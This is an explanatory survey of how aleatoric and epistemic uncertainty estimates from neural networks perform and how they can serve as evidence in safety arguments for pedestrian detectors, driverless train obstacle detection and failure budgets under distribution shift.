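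A low correlation alone does not show that the estimates are accurate, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the entropy. The Mahalanobis method was best at detecting artificially corrupted images, but it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had trained on those corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions became slightly more severe. The aleatoric estimates were also weak, since for almost all methods their rank correlation with disagreement between human annotators was only 0.37 to 0.46.

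Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that a high correlation between the two estimates may be correct. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Their reference value for aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of these labels, and their reference value for epistemic uncertainty is regret, the network's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. The two reference values have a rank correlation of 0.87, so even perfect estimates would be strongly correlated on these images. One possible reason is that networks make most of their avoidable errors on images that people find ambiguous.

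This objection weakens the CIFAR-10 result considerably, but not the one for ImageNet, where the unavoidable part appears to be smaller. Nor does it show that current methods separate the uncertainties when the true values differ. To test this, Paplhám and colleagues considered a system that may decline to answer and has to limit both its total error and its regret. They prove that the best rule is to decline when

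(1 − λ)*A* + λ*E*

exceeds a threshold, where *A* is the true aleatoric uncertainty, *E* is the true regret, and λ lies between ½ and 1. A method with two good estimates could imitate this rule for any λ.

Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on two image sets, Pig and Treeversity#6, where total error and regret rank the images differently. They scored each method's distance from the best possible rules on a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random). For the median method, combining both estimates reduced this distance by only 4% on Pig (to 0.40) and 9% on Treeversity#6 (to 0.28) compared with the better single estimate.

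Human labels only approximate the truth, so Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, created problems with known answers instead. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outcomes from known functions with known noise. They could then calculate both uncertainties and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods. They also subtracted the correlation between the two true uncertainties from the correlation between a method's estimates of them. A positive difference means that the method's estimates are more correlated than they should be.

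| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Difference if epistemic means variance | Difference if epistemic means excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG, which uses decision trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Here "variance" is the spread of the functions that could plausibly be the true one, given the data. "Excess error" also includes the trained model's bias. With the variance definition, the problem is milder than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, and ensembles do not have it. But an engineer who wants to find correctable errors needs the definition that includes bias, and with that definition all the methods in the table produce estimates that are too strongly correlated with each other.

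The estimates varied widely in accuracy, with rank correlations with true excess error from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and correlations with true noise from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric ones. Every method's epistemic estimate matched the variance better than the excess error. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation were not necessarily the most accurate. Their experiments cover only regression, so they do not directly test the entropy formula for classification.

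### Choosing which data to collect

Supporters of the split can point to active learning. If developers always label the example with the highest total uncertainty, they may keep paying for labels of the dark strip behind the van, although either label is equally likely. A rule based on mutual information would stop selecting the strip once the members agreed on a probability of 50%.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced such a rule, called BALD. In the paper's classification experiments, BALD performed best overall and on average needed the fewest labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) found that separating the uncertainties helps to identify informative regions even when the noise varies between inputs or has two peaks. The benefit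 depends on careful training. In experiments in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a standard training method fitted the training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately.

These successes do not prove that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty correctly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which BALD chose better data than total entropy, even though it was often the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The paper suggests that BALD works because it approximates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, and active learning usually looks only a few labels ahead.

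More recent results are less favourable. Hofman and colleagues tested many methods on two sets of tabular data and on CIFAR-10. Selecting data by total uncertainty worked at least as well as selecting it by epistemic uncertainty, and consistently better on the tabular data. Most methods did not beat random selection on the tabular data. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. They caution that the ranking of methods can change considerably between data sets.

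Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not identify useful data to label. Paplhám and colleagues could calculate the true regret for each candidate image, and on most of their data sets, choosing images by regret worked about as well as random selection, or worse. The value of a label depends on how it changes the model's predictions for other images, not only on the error at that image. Active learning is therefore a poor test of whether a method separates the two uncertainties, whether the results are good or bad.

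*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) provides better evidence for separation. Concept bottleneck models first predict features that people can understand, called concepts, and then predict the final answer from them. The epistemic estimate came from disagreement within an ensemble, and the aleatoric estimate came from a separate part of the model that learned to estimate ambiguity. Epistemic estimates were higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while aleatoric estimates were nearly the same for both. Replacing the most epistemically uncertain concepts with their correct values also had a different effect from replacing the most aleatorically uncertain ones.

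As with the Mahalanobis pair, the two estimates came from different mechanisms instead of a single formula. But the aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only when the training data recorded it. To get such data, a car manufacturer would have to pay several people to label the same images.

### Sorting missed pedestrians by their estimates

Suppose an engineer uses the estimates to sort the detector's 200 misses. Those with a high aleatoric estimate go into the failure budget, and those with a high epistemic estimate go back to the developers. If the two estimates rank the images almost identically, most misses that are high on one will also be high on the other. Where each miss goes will then depend mainly on the engineer's thresholds, not on what caused the miss.

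More accurate estimates would solve this only if noise and insufficient learning affected different images. If the detector's images resembled CIFAR-10H, many misses would belong in both groups, because the images would be ambiguous and the network would also have learned too little about them. Misses that every ensemble member makes confidently would score low on both estimates and belong to neither group. Correlated estimates therefore cannot sort failures into two categories, and the engineer would have to examine the images, labels and training data behind each miss.

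## Uncertainty estimates as evidence in a safety argument

Before a car with the pedestrian detector goes on sale, its maker has to present a safety argument, or assurance case. The argument sets out claims about the system, the evidence for each claim and the assumptions behind them, so that an assessor can check the reasoning. Uncertainty estimates can serve as evidence even though they cannot reliably sort the detector's 200 misses by cause. Engineers can enter the estimates in a failure budget, use them to raise an alarm while the car is driving, or turn them into an upper bound on the error rate in the current conditions.

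### A share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe work out a budget for their classifier of left and right objects, assuming that the answer "right" for a left object is dangerous. SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. They give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's share as

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The split is necessary because engineers have to estimate the mean and spread of the left readings from a sample. They calculate a confidence limit for each parameter, which the true value exceeds with probability γ. α is the misclassification rate when both parameters are at their limits. If neither true value exceeds its limit, the real error rate is at most α. The chance that at least one does is at most 2γ, and engineers count every such case as a failure.

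The limits have to be pessimistic. Errors on left objects become more frequent if the left mean is closer to the threshold or the spread is larger, so both need upper limits. Braband and Schäbe say this correctly in words, but their formulas subtract the safety margin from the left mean and add it to the right mean. That moves the two groups apart and makes the errors look rarer. The upper limit should be

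m_L + *t* · σ_L / √*n*

where m_L and σ_L are the estimates from *n* left objects, and *t* is the value that a variable with the appropriate t distribution exceeds with probability γ.

The classifier can pass or fail depending on whether the margin is added to the mean or subtracted from it. For a sample of 1,000 left objects with mean 0 and spread 1, γ = 0.0125 gives upper limits of about 0.07 for the mean and 1.05 for the spread. With a threshold of 2, α is then 0.033 and the total is 0.058, which is over budget. If the margin were subtracted from the mean, α would be just under 0.025 and the classifier would pass.

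It can also pass legitimately, because the split between α and γ is a free choice. With γ = 0.001, the limits widen to 0.10 and 1.07 and α rises to 0.038, but the total falls to 0.040. About 0.023 of this total is aleatoric, the error rate that would remain if the parameters were known exactly. The other 0.017 comes from not knowing them exactly and is epistemic, since a larger sample would reduce it. Braband and Schäbe count both against the budget for random failures.

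The two parts behave differently in use, however. The aleatoric part is the share of demands on which the system fails, like the failures of a relay. The 2γ is the chance that the engineers have misjudged a parameter, and if they have, the error rate is too high in every unit throughout its life. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that γ is such a probability only in a Bayesian interpretation with a suitable prior. Adding it to α gives a cautious total, but no one should expect to observe that total as a failure rate.

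For SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, and Braband and Schäbe leave the calculation to the reader. Dividing this limit in the same proportions gives the algorithm 0.00005, with α = 0.000025 and γ = 0.0000125. The threshold must then lie at least 4.06 spreads from the left mean, even at the pessimistic values. A single reading, with a threshold two spreads away, has an error rate about 900 times α. Averaging four readings reduces the rate to about 0.000032, which is still above α.

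At this level the result also depends on the normal distribution being accurate four standard deviations from its mean, where a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no readings. If one left object in 10,000 gave an anomalous reading beyond the threshold, those objects alone would use up the SIL 4 limit. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the engineers know the true form of the distribution.

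There is no comparable formula for a neural network. Braband and Schäbe therefore pose a research challenge about a problem that sounds almost trivial. Given a set of points in a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule, the challenge is to train a classifier of any kind and justify its safety under an accepted standard. They think that if nobody can do this under assumptions that engineers can check, at least some kinds of AI algorithm are unusable in safety-related systems.

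### Diagnostic coverage of an uncertainty threshold

Aravantinos and Schlicht consider using uncertainty estimates as a fault detector the most promising approach because it avoids having to establish what an uncertainty of, say, 0.3 means in reality. A fault is either present or absent, so they regard the exact uncertainty value as irrelevant to safety. To measure diagnostic coverage, engineers define the faults, choose a threshold, and count how many faulty outputs have an uncertainty above it.

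In the pedestrian detector's test, 200 of 10,000 frames are faulty. If 150 of them have uncertainty above the threshold, the coverage is 75%, and 50 frames, or 0.5% of all frames, are wrong without a warning. The alarm will also flag some correct frames, and if it flags 5% of the 9,800, that makes 490 false alarms, about 2.5 for every real fault. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. A lower threshold might raise the coverage to 95%, but if it also flagged 30% of the correct frames, the car would spend much of its time responding to false alarms.

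The hardware part of ISO 26262 grades a diagnostic mechanism's coverage as low, medium or high, with typical values of 60%, 90% and 99%. An uncertainty threshold with 75% coverage would lie between low and medium. The comparison is only approximate because the hardware grades refer to lists of known faults that engineers can inject deliberately, such as a memory cell stuck at one value, whereas the threshold's coverage depends on which scenes are in the test set.

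An overall coverage figure can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose 160 of the 200 faulty frames show people who are blurred or partly hidden, and the monitor flags 144 of them. The other 40 show riders on the unfamiliar scooter, and it flags only 6. Overall coverage is still 75%, but it is 90% for the first group and 15% for the second. The monitor would protect well against ambiguous scenes but hardly at all against the gap in the training data.

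Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets a separate coverage requirement for each class of error. The safety argument has to show that the model meets its target for that class and that runtime measures detect enough of the remaining errors. False detections are comparatively easy to filter out. For example, a runtime check can reject a pedestrian who appears to jump ten metres between frames. Missed pedestrians are harder to catch because the model has produced no output to check, so detecting them may require a comparison with another sensor. Where no runtime measure works, Burton places stricter requirements on the design.

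Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, measured the trade-off between undetected errors and false alarms. They defined two quantities, both as shares of all predictions:

- The remaining error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong but count as certain.
- The remaining accuracy rate is the share that are right and count as certain.

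For the pedestrian detector with 490 false alarms, the remaining error rate is 0.5% and the remaining accuracy rate is 93.1%. Henne and colleagues compared five methods on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and the small images of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a threshold could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but the remaining accuracy rate would fall to 75%. The system would then reject 23% of images, more than half of which would have been classified correctly. On the digits, where the networks already made few errors, the error rate fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of accuracy.

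Ensembles did best on all three data sets. A small ordinary network's own confidence worked better than Henne and colleagues had expected, but a larger network's was much less useful. *How to teach an AI to question itself*, a plain-language account from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, adds that the ranking of methods changes with the network architecture and when the test data differ from the training data, so it doesn't recommend one method for every use.

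Engineers can make all of these measurements without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A car should slow down whether its detector's uncertainty comes from fog or from an unfamiliar vehicle. The distinction becomes useful later, when developers decide whether to add a sensor or collect more images.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Coverage is an average over a whole test, but a car also needs an estimate of how reliable its detector is in current conditions, such as rain. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper for this purpose. It treats the model as a black box and estimates how likely the model's output is to be wrong.

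*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes three sources of uncertainty that a wrapper distinguishes. Model fit concerns the model's limitations, which ordinary testing can measure. Input quality concerns conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance concerns the chance that someone is using the model outside the conditions it was built for, such as in another country.

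To handle input quality, developers record these conditions for many test cases, along with whether the model was right. A decision tree then divides the cases into groups with similar error rates, such as "heavy rain, pedestrian more than 15 metres away". The developers use fresh data to calculate an upper confidence limit on each group's error rate. During a drive, the wrapper finds the group that fits the current conditions and outputs that group's limit, along with an estimate of whether the car is still within the intended scope.

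If the detector misses the pedestrian in 40 of 1,000 fresh frames in one group, the measured error rate is 4%, and the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 5.7%. With 4 misses in 100 frames, the measured rate is the same but the limit is about 11%. The reported limit reflects both the measured error rate and the uncertainty about it, much like Braband and Schäbe's α + 2γ. The wrapper accounts for this uncertainty by raising the limit instead of giving it a separate share of the budget.

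The three sources do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Rain causes aleatoric uncertainty by destroying information, but some errors in rain are epistemic and would disappear if the developers trained on more rainy images. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) attributes to data quality any uncertainty in a test beyond what model fit explains. If the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in good conditions and 4% in heavy rain, the difference of 3.5 percentage points counts as data-quality uncertainty. Engineers can measure this difference, unlike the Bayes error.

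The 2018 paper also points out that nobody can check an individual uncertainty estimate. The detector either finds the pedestrian in a given frame or misses it, so a stated error probability of 4% can be tested only over many frames.

Hard boundaries between groups are a practical weakness because a pedestrian who moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away may fall into a group with a very different error rate. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives using a pedestrian detector on simulated street scenes. All five reduced the jumps, and random forests, which average many decision trees, gave the most promising scores. But the results were harder to interpret and took longer to compute, which matters if an assessor has to understand each figure and the car has to act on it.

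Other researchers have extended the method to systems that combine several successive measurements from one source (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023) and to numerical medical data (*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, 2023).

### Combining test results with other evidence

A wrapper's figures become part of a safety argument only when engineers connect them to a target. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* for a network that recognises stop signs on German public roads. The dangerous event is a missed sign without a warning, and its probability must stay below 0.002, at a statistical confidence of 99.99%.

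If testing were the only evidence, the network could miss at most 148 signs in 100,000 test images, rather than the 200 that the target might suggest, because the upper confidence limit must also meet the target. Kläs and colleagues then add what the test does not cover.

A use is out of scope if the car has crossed into France or the design of the signs has changed. Such cases are assumed to make up 0.05% of uses, and the network is assumed to fail in all of them. However, an alarm that detects 85 of 200 missed signs makes the requirement easier to meet. Its observed coverage is 42.5%, but only 30% is credited because there are so few cases. Satellite positioning can reveal that the car has left Germany, which is assumed to account for half of the out-of-scope cases, and it is credited with detecting 99% of those.

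Finally, the test labels may be wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of labels are faulty and that each fault hides a missed sign. With testing alone, this assumption lowers the number of observed misses allowed from 148 to 63.

| Evidence included | Highest permissible failure probability in testing | With 0.1% faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
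| Alarm for missed signs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of leaving Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Each row adds to the evidence in the row above it. The label faults matter more than either runtime measure, and they are systematic failures that a network's own uncertainty estimate cannot reveal.

Kläs and colleagues also interpret the numbers differently from Braband and Schäbe. They regard the network's errors as systematic. But systematic faults that remain after development still contribute to the failure rate of the whole safety function, so Kläs and colleagues estimate how often use will trigger these faults. They can compare this estimate with a target without reclassifying the errors as random. Even if the target is met, a separate part of the argument has to show that the developers have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable.

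Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare each image with the training data. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but consider it questionable to give them numerical credit in the safety calculation. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar images, but they cannot measure what share of unfamiliar images it catches, because they have no representative sample of those images.

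### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this kind of calculation to a complete system. The system is for freight trains with no staff on board, travelling at up to 120 km/h on ordinary lines. The dangerous event is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The tolerable rate of this event is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3.

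The system consists of three modules. Each has two camera channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. Gleirscher and colleagues found no published evidence of channels that miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their main example.

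If the channels fail independently, both channels of a module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016. With two obstacles or degraded images per day, a single module would fail dangerously about

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴

times per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match their own inputs, but either figure is hundreds of times too high. For three independent modules the result is

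(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

per hour, almost 300 times better than required. Six channels that each miss one obstacle in 25 would thus make up a system suitable for SIL 3.

This argument depends on the channels failing independently. At the tolerable rate, all six channels may miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 cases. If one obstacle in 10,000 were of a kind that every channel misses, perhaps a dark object in front of a dark background, the rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 80 times the limit. Such shared errors are plausible, because all the tested architectures failed on the same inputs in the experiments on farmland and skin images.

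Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence between channels. For each image, they identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer and check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test is a sensible way to find channels that work alike, but it does not justify multiplying their error probabilities, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss an object that barely stands out from its surroundings.

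They also propose a test for obstacles that the network has never learned to recognise. Testers sort the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups, each made up of images that the network treats alike. They then draw random obstacle pictures until every group has appeared at least once. Next, they assume that there is one more group, made up of obstacles that the network overlooks and occurring with a given probability, and calculate how many more pictures they would have to draw to find it. If it still hasn't appeared by then, they conclude with a stated confidence that no such group exists. This quantifies a form of epistemic uncertainty, but only for obstacles that occur in their picture collection.

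The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues say that the network's errors are systematic, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a newer American standard for autonomous products, which allows for systematic failures left over from imperfect training. They nevertheless multiply the channels' error probabilities as they would for random hardware faults. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the method further and conclude that freight and metro trains of this design can be certified. They consider certification infeasible for high-speed passenger trains because current obstacle detection is not reliable enough above 120 km/h.

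### Uncertainty in the assurance argument

The engineers assume that the six channels are independent, and no channel's output could show whether they are. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) therefore distinguishes uncertainty in a model's predictions from assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence in the safety argument itself. Assurance uncertainty shows up as an unknown difference between the failure rate engineers estimated and the rate that occurs in use.

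They grade it with a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the pedestrian detector, its four levels look like this:

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | The strip of cloth behind the van may be a person or a coat |
| 2 | Limited precision of a measured probability | The true miss rate may be 1.7% or 2.3% instead of 2% |
| 3 | Incomplete or invalid evidence | The test images may not represent the roads where the car will drive |
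| 4 | Missing knowledge of how things are related | The definition of "pedestrian" may leave out people sitting on a kerb |

Variances and confidence intervals describe levels 1 and 2. At level 3, engineers can at best give subjective probabilities, and at level 4 they must rely mainly on judgement. A model's epistemic uncertainty does not fit into any one row. The detector may report no uncertainty when it classifies a seated person as not a pedestrian, while an assessor who has read the labelling instructions has good reason to doubt the safety argument.

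Burton and Herd suggest reducing such doubts by simplifying the task. A car that has to stop for any obstacle, human or not, no longer depends on a complete definition of a pedestrian. Engineers can also restrict where the car may drive and relax the restriction as they learn more from its use.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to update the safety argument during operation. They first use a hazard analysis and fault trees to identify dangerous operating conditions for an automated parking system. They then combine these conditions with the data and model uncertainties in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. While the car is parking, the network uses current observations of the surroundings to compute the object detector's expected performance and the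 variance around it.

*CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitors that report only whether a constraint has been violated and give no failure probability that engineers could use in the rest of the argument. It adds that the conditions may also be uncertain. If a car's sensors indicate a 70% chance of heavy rain, and the detector misses 4% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.5% otherwise, the expected miss rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 2.95%. A monitor that only decided whether it was raining heavily would report 4% or 0.5%.

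*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the idea to the argument's claims. An engineer can use subjective logic, which evidential networks also draw on, to distinguish a claim with conflicting evidence from one that has barely been tested. The engineer can then lower the confidence in either claim when observations from the road begin to contradict it.

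## What distribution shift does to the correspondence

Engineers collect the evidence for a safety argument before a car goes on sale. Distribution shift occurs when the roads, the weather or drivers' habits later differ from those in the data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and attributed most robustness problems of trained models to distribution shift.

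Shift affects both halves of the proposed match. It changes the failure rates that make aleatoric errors resemble random failures, and it creates ignorance that epistemic estimates often miss. How it does so depends on which part of the data changes. The probability of meeting input *x* together with outcome *y* is

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*)

Distribution shift can change the mix of inputs p(*x*) but not the relation p(*y* | *x*). It can also change the relation while the inputs look the same, or introduce inputs that the training data did not contain.

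### A changed mix of inputs

Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 0.1% of daytime frames and 5% of night-time frames. If *n* is the share of frames recorded at night, its overall error rate is

P(error) = 0.001 · (1 − *n*) + 0.05 · *n*

With 10% night driving the rate is about 0.6%, and with 50% it is about 2.6%. The model has not changed, so it performs just as well on any given frame as before. If each frame counted as a demand, this increase would move the detector from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 1 range, crossing over at about 18% night driving.

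The irreducible part of the rate changes too. If the best possible classifier for this camera would err on 0.05% of day frames and 3% of night frames, the Bayes error rises from about 0.35% to 1.5%. An engineer could not enter either figure in a failure budget without stating the share of night driving. A relay's failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature, but engineers can describe those with a few numbers. A detector's operational profile, in contrast, covers everything its camera may see.

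Errors under this kind of shift still look random, because they arrive at unpredictable times and at a stable, though new, rate. An engineer can correct the calculation without changing the model if the test measured the day and night error rates separately and the new share of night driving is known. But the corrected figure is less certain. A test of 10,000 frames with 10% at night contains only 1,000 night frames, so the 5% night error rate has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same test puts the overall rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.7% for the original mix, and between 1.9% and 3.2% for the new one. The 5% may also be wrong if the extra night driving is on unlit country roads and the test used lit streets.

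A car cannot detect this shift from one frame, because its training data included night frames. A monitor would have to count night frames over many journeys.

### A changed relation between input and outcome

Suppose again that 30% of the training scenes with the strip of dark cloth behind a van contained a person, so that "coat" was the best answer. The manufacturer then sells the cars in a town where people often step out from behind vans, and the share rises to 60%. The network still outputs "coat" and is now wrong 60% of the time instead of 30%, while the best classifier for the town would output "person" and be wrong 40% of the time.

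The images are the same as before, so the uncertainty estimates do not change. Every member of an ensemble still gives a person a probability of 30%, which is now wrong, yet the epistemic estimate stays near zero. The noise estimate is still almost correct, since the true variance has only risen from 0.21 to 0.24.

This error fits neither failure category well. Of the 60%, 40 points come from ambiguity that no retraining would remove, while the other 20 have a definite cause, outdated training data, that retraining would fix. An engineer who sees only the missed pedestrians cannot tell which misses come from ambiguity and which from outdated data.

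Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured how an ensemble responds when the world changes in this way. They trained three networks to predict what the camera of a simulated robot would show next as the robot pushed a T-shaped block. A separate readout converted the predictions into block positions, so they could measure the error in pixels. They then changed the simulation partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run that had no change. On a slippery floor, the position error rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while the ensemble's disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% went off in only 2% of the slippery runs. A change in lighting that left the physics untouched raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

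The networks received the last three real frames, so in principle they could have detected the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak altered these inputs and found that the networks did not use the block's response to earlier pushes. The researchers therefore do not expect a more varied ensemble to help, since all its members would fail to use the same evidence. The difference between each prediction and the frame that followed was a better signal, rising to 2.08 times its normal value, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted. The experiment covers one simulated task and three networks, so it shows that disagreement can fall when errors rise, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

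### New kinds of input

The detector's error on the stand-up scooter with a cabin looks systematic, because it will probably recur until developers collect images of such scooters. Its timing is as unpredictable as a random failure's, but its rate, unlike that of the night-time errors, is unknown because the test contained no scooters.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distinguish such cases from changed versions of familiar inputs by whether the correct label is still among the model's classes. Someone riding the scooter may still count as a pedestrian, in which case the detector has the right class and lacks only examples. If the specification doesn't cover people in cabins, somebody has to decide what the right answer is before the model can be retrained.

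### How uncertainty estimates respond to shift

Epistemic estimates should rise on unfamiliar inputs, and researchers often judge them by whether they do. In an early large comparison of methods, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images at five intensities. They measured each method's calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the distorted CIFAR-10 images, the median error was 0.127 for an ordinary network and 0.037 for an ensemble of ten. The upper quartiles were 0.288 and 0.110.

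Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell for every method as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most robust overall, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the advantage did not come from size alone. On a harder problem, which included DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the best method's predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. These measurements concern total uncertainty, however, and do not show whether the epistemic part worked as intended.

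Newer experiments separate the two estimates. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) moved the most extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. The table gives the average variances for the paper's California data set and the squared error, calculated from the typical errors the paper reports.

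| Method | Noise estimate, familiar data | Noise estimate, shifted data | Epistemic estimate, familiar data | Epistemic estimate, shifted data | Squared error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 | about 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.176 | about 0.29 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.386 | about 0.03 |

The ensemble's epistemic estimate rose almost 400-fold, enough to raise an alarm. But it was much too high to use in a safety calculation, since the total variance was about 13 times the squared error. The single network instead underestimated its error. On a second data set, about diabetes, the shift barely changed the errors, and the estimates rightly stayed about the same.

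The noise estimates in the table also rose, by a factor of three to five. A network learns to estimate noise from training data, just as it learns to predict, so its estimates for extreme values are extrapolations. They are not evidence of whether the true noise rose there. An engineer who used them in the budget for random failures would be relying on figures that no data support.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) found the same contrast between the estimates in climate forecasting. The study trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated oceans to predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. One ensemble was trained only on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 and then made forecasts for years up to 2098. As the simulated climate warmed and errors grew, disagreement between the networks rose reliably, while the aleatoric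 estimate became less reliable and behaved counterintuitively.

Several other results are favourable to epistemic estimates:

- *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) concerns instabilities in fusion reactors. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the least ensemble disagreement and 18.3 in the quarter with the most.
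- In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026), the epistemic uncertainty of time-series models rose with the distance between new data and training data overall, although some more distant data sets scored lower than nearer ones.
- *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) reports that all the estimates almost always rose as a quantum system moved away from its training conditions, the epistemic one most consistently.

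The quantum experiment also shows a difficulty in sorting errors by cause. The researchers added random timing errors to data for a network trained without them. Although these errors are noise, the epistemic estimate responded more strongly than the aleatoric one. This is reasonable because the training data contained no such noise, but an engineer who took the estimate as a sign of systematic failure would look for a gap in the training data instead of a fault in the clock.

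The results on images conflict. Hofman and colleagues trained models on ImageNet and measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher epistemic estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. Deep ensembles reached between 72% and 85% on four sets of unfamiliar images, better than a single network, while evidential methods were among the worst. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better still, reaching 95% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. Despite the objections to mutual information as a measure of ignorance, it was also the best measure for this task in Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*.

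Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, got a less encouraging result with the same two kinds of image. They tested an ensemble of five models on 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers, and found that epistemic estimates were not systematically higher for the house numbers. When they discarded the most uncertain images to improve accuracy on the rest, the epistemic estimate was the worst measure for choosing which to discard, and the aleatoric estimate was better.

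The tasks may explain part of the difference. When images are discarded to improve accuracy, a method also benefits from finding familiar images that the network gets wrong, many of which are ambiguous. Aldomà and colleagues also compared images with similar aleatoric estimates, which hides any advantage that comes from both estimates rising together. Their result still suggests that the estimates will sort failures poorly, because sorting requires the epistemic estimate to provide information that the aleatoric one does not.

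They also argue mathematically that an ensemble of *M* members cannot produce an epistemic estimate above log₂ *M* bits, which is 2.3 bits for five members, so very different degrees of shift may produce similar estimates. For a detector with two classes, the limit is 1 bit however many networks it has. This limit seems less important than the failures well below it, such as the one on the slippery floor, where disagreement could have risen much further but fell instead.

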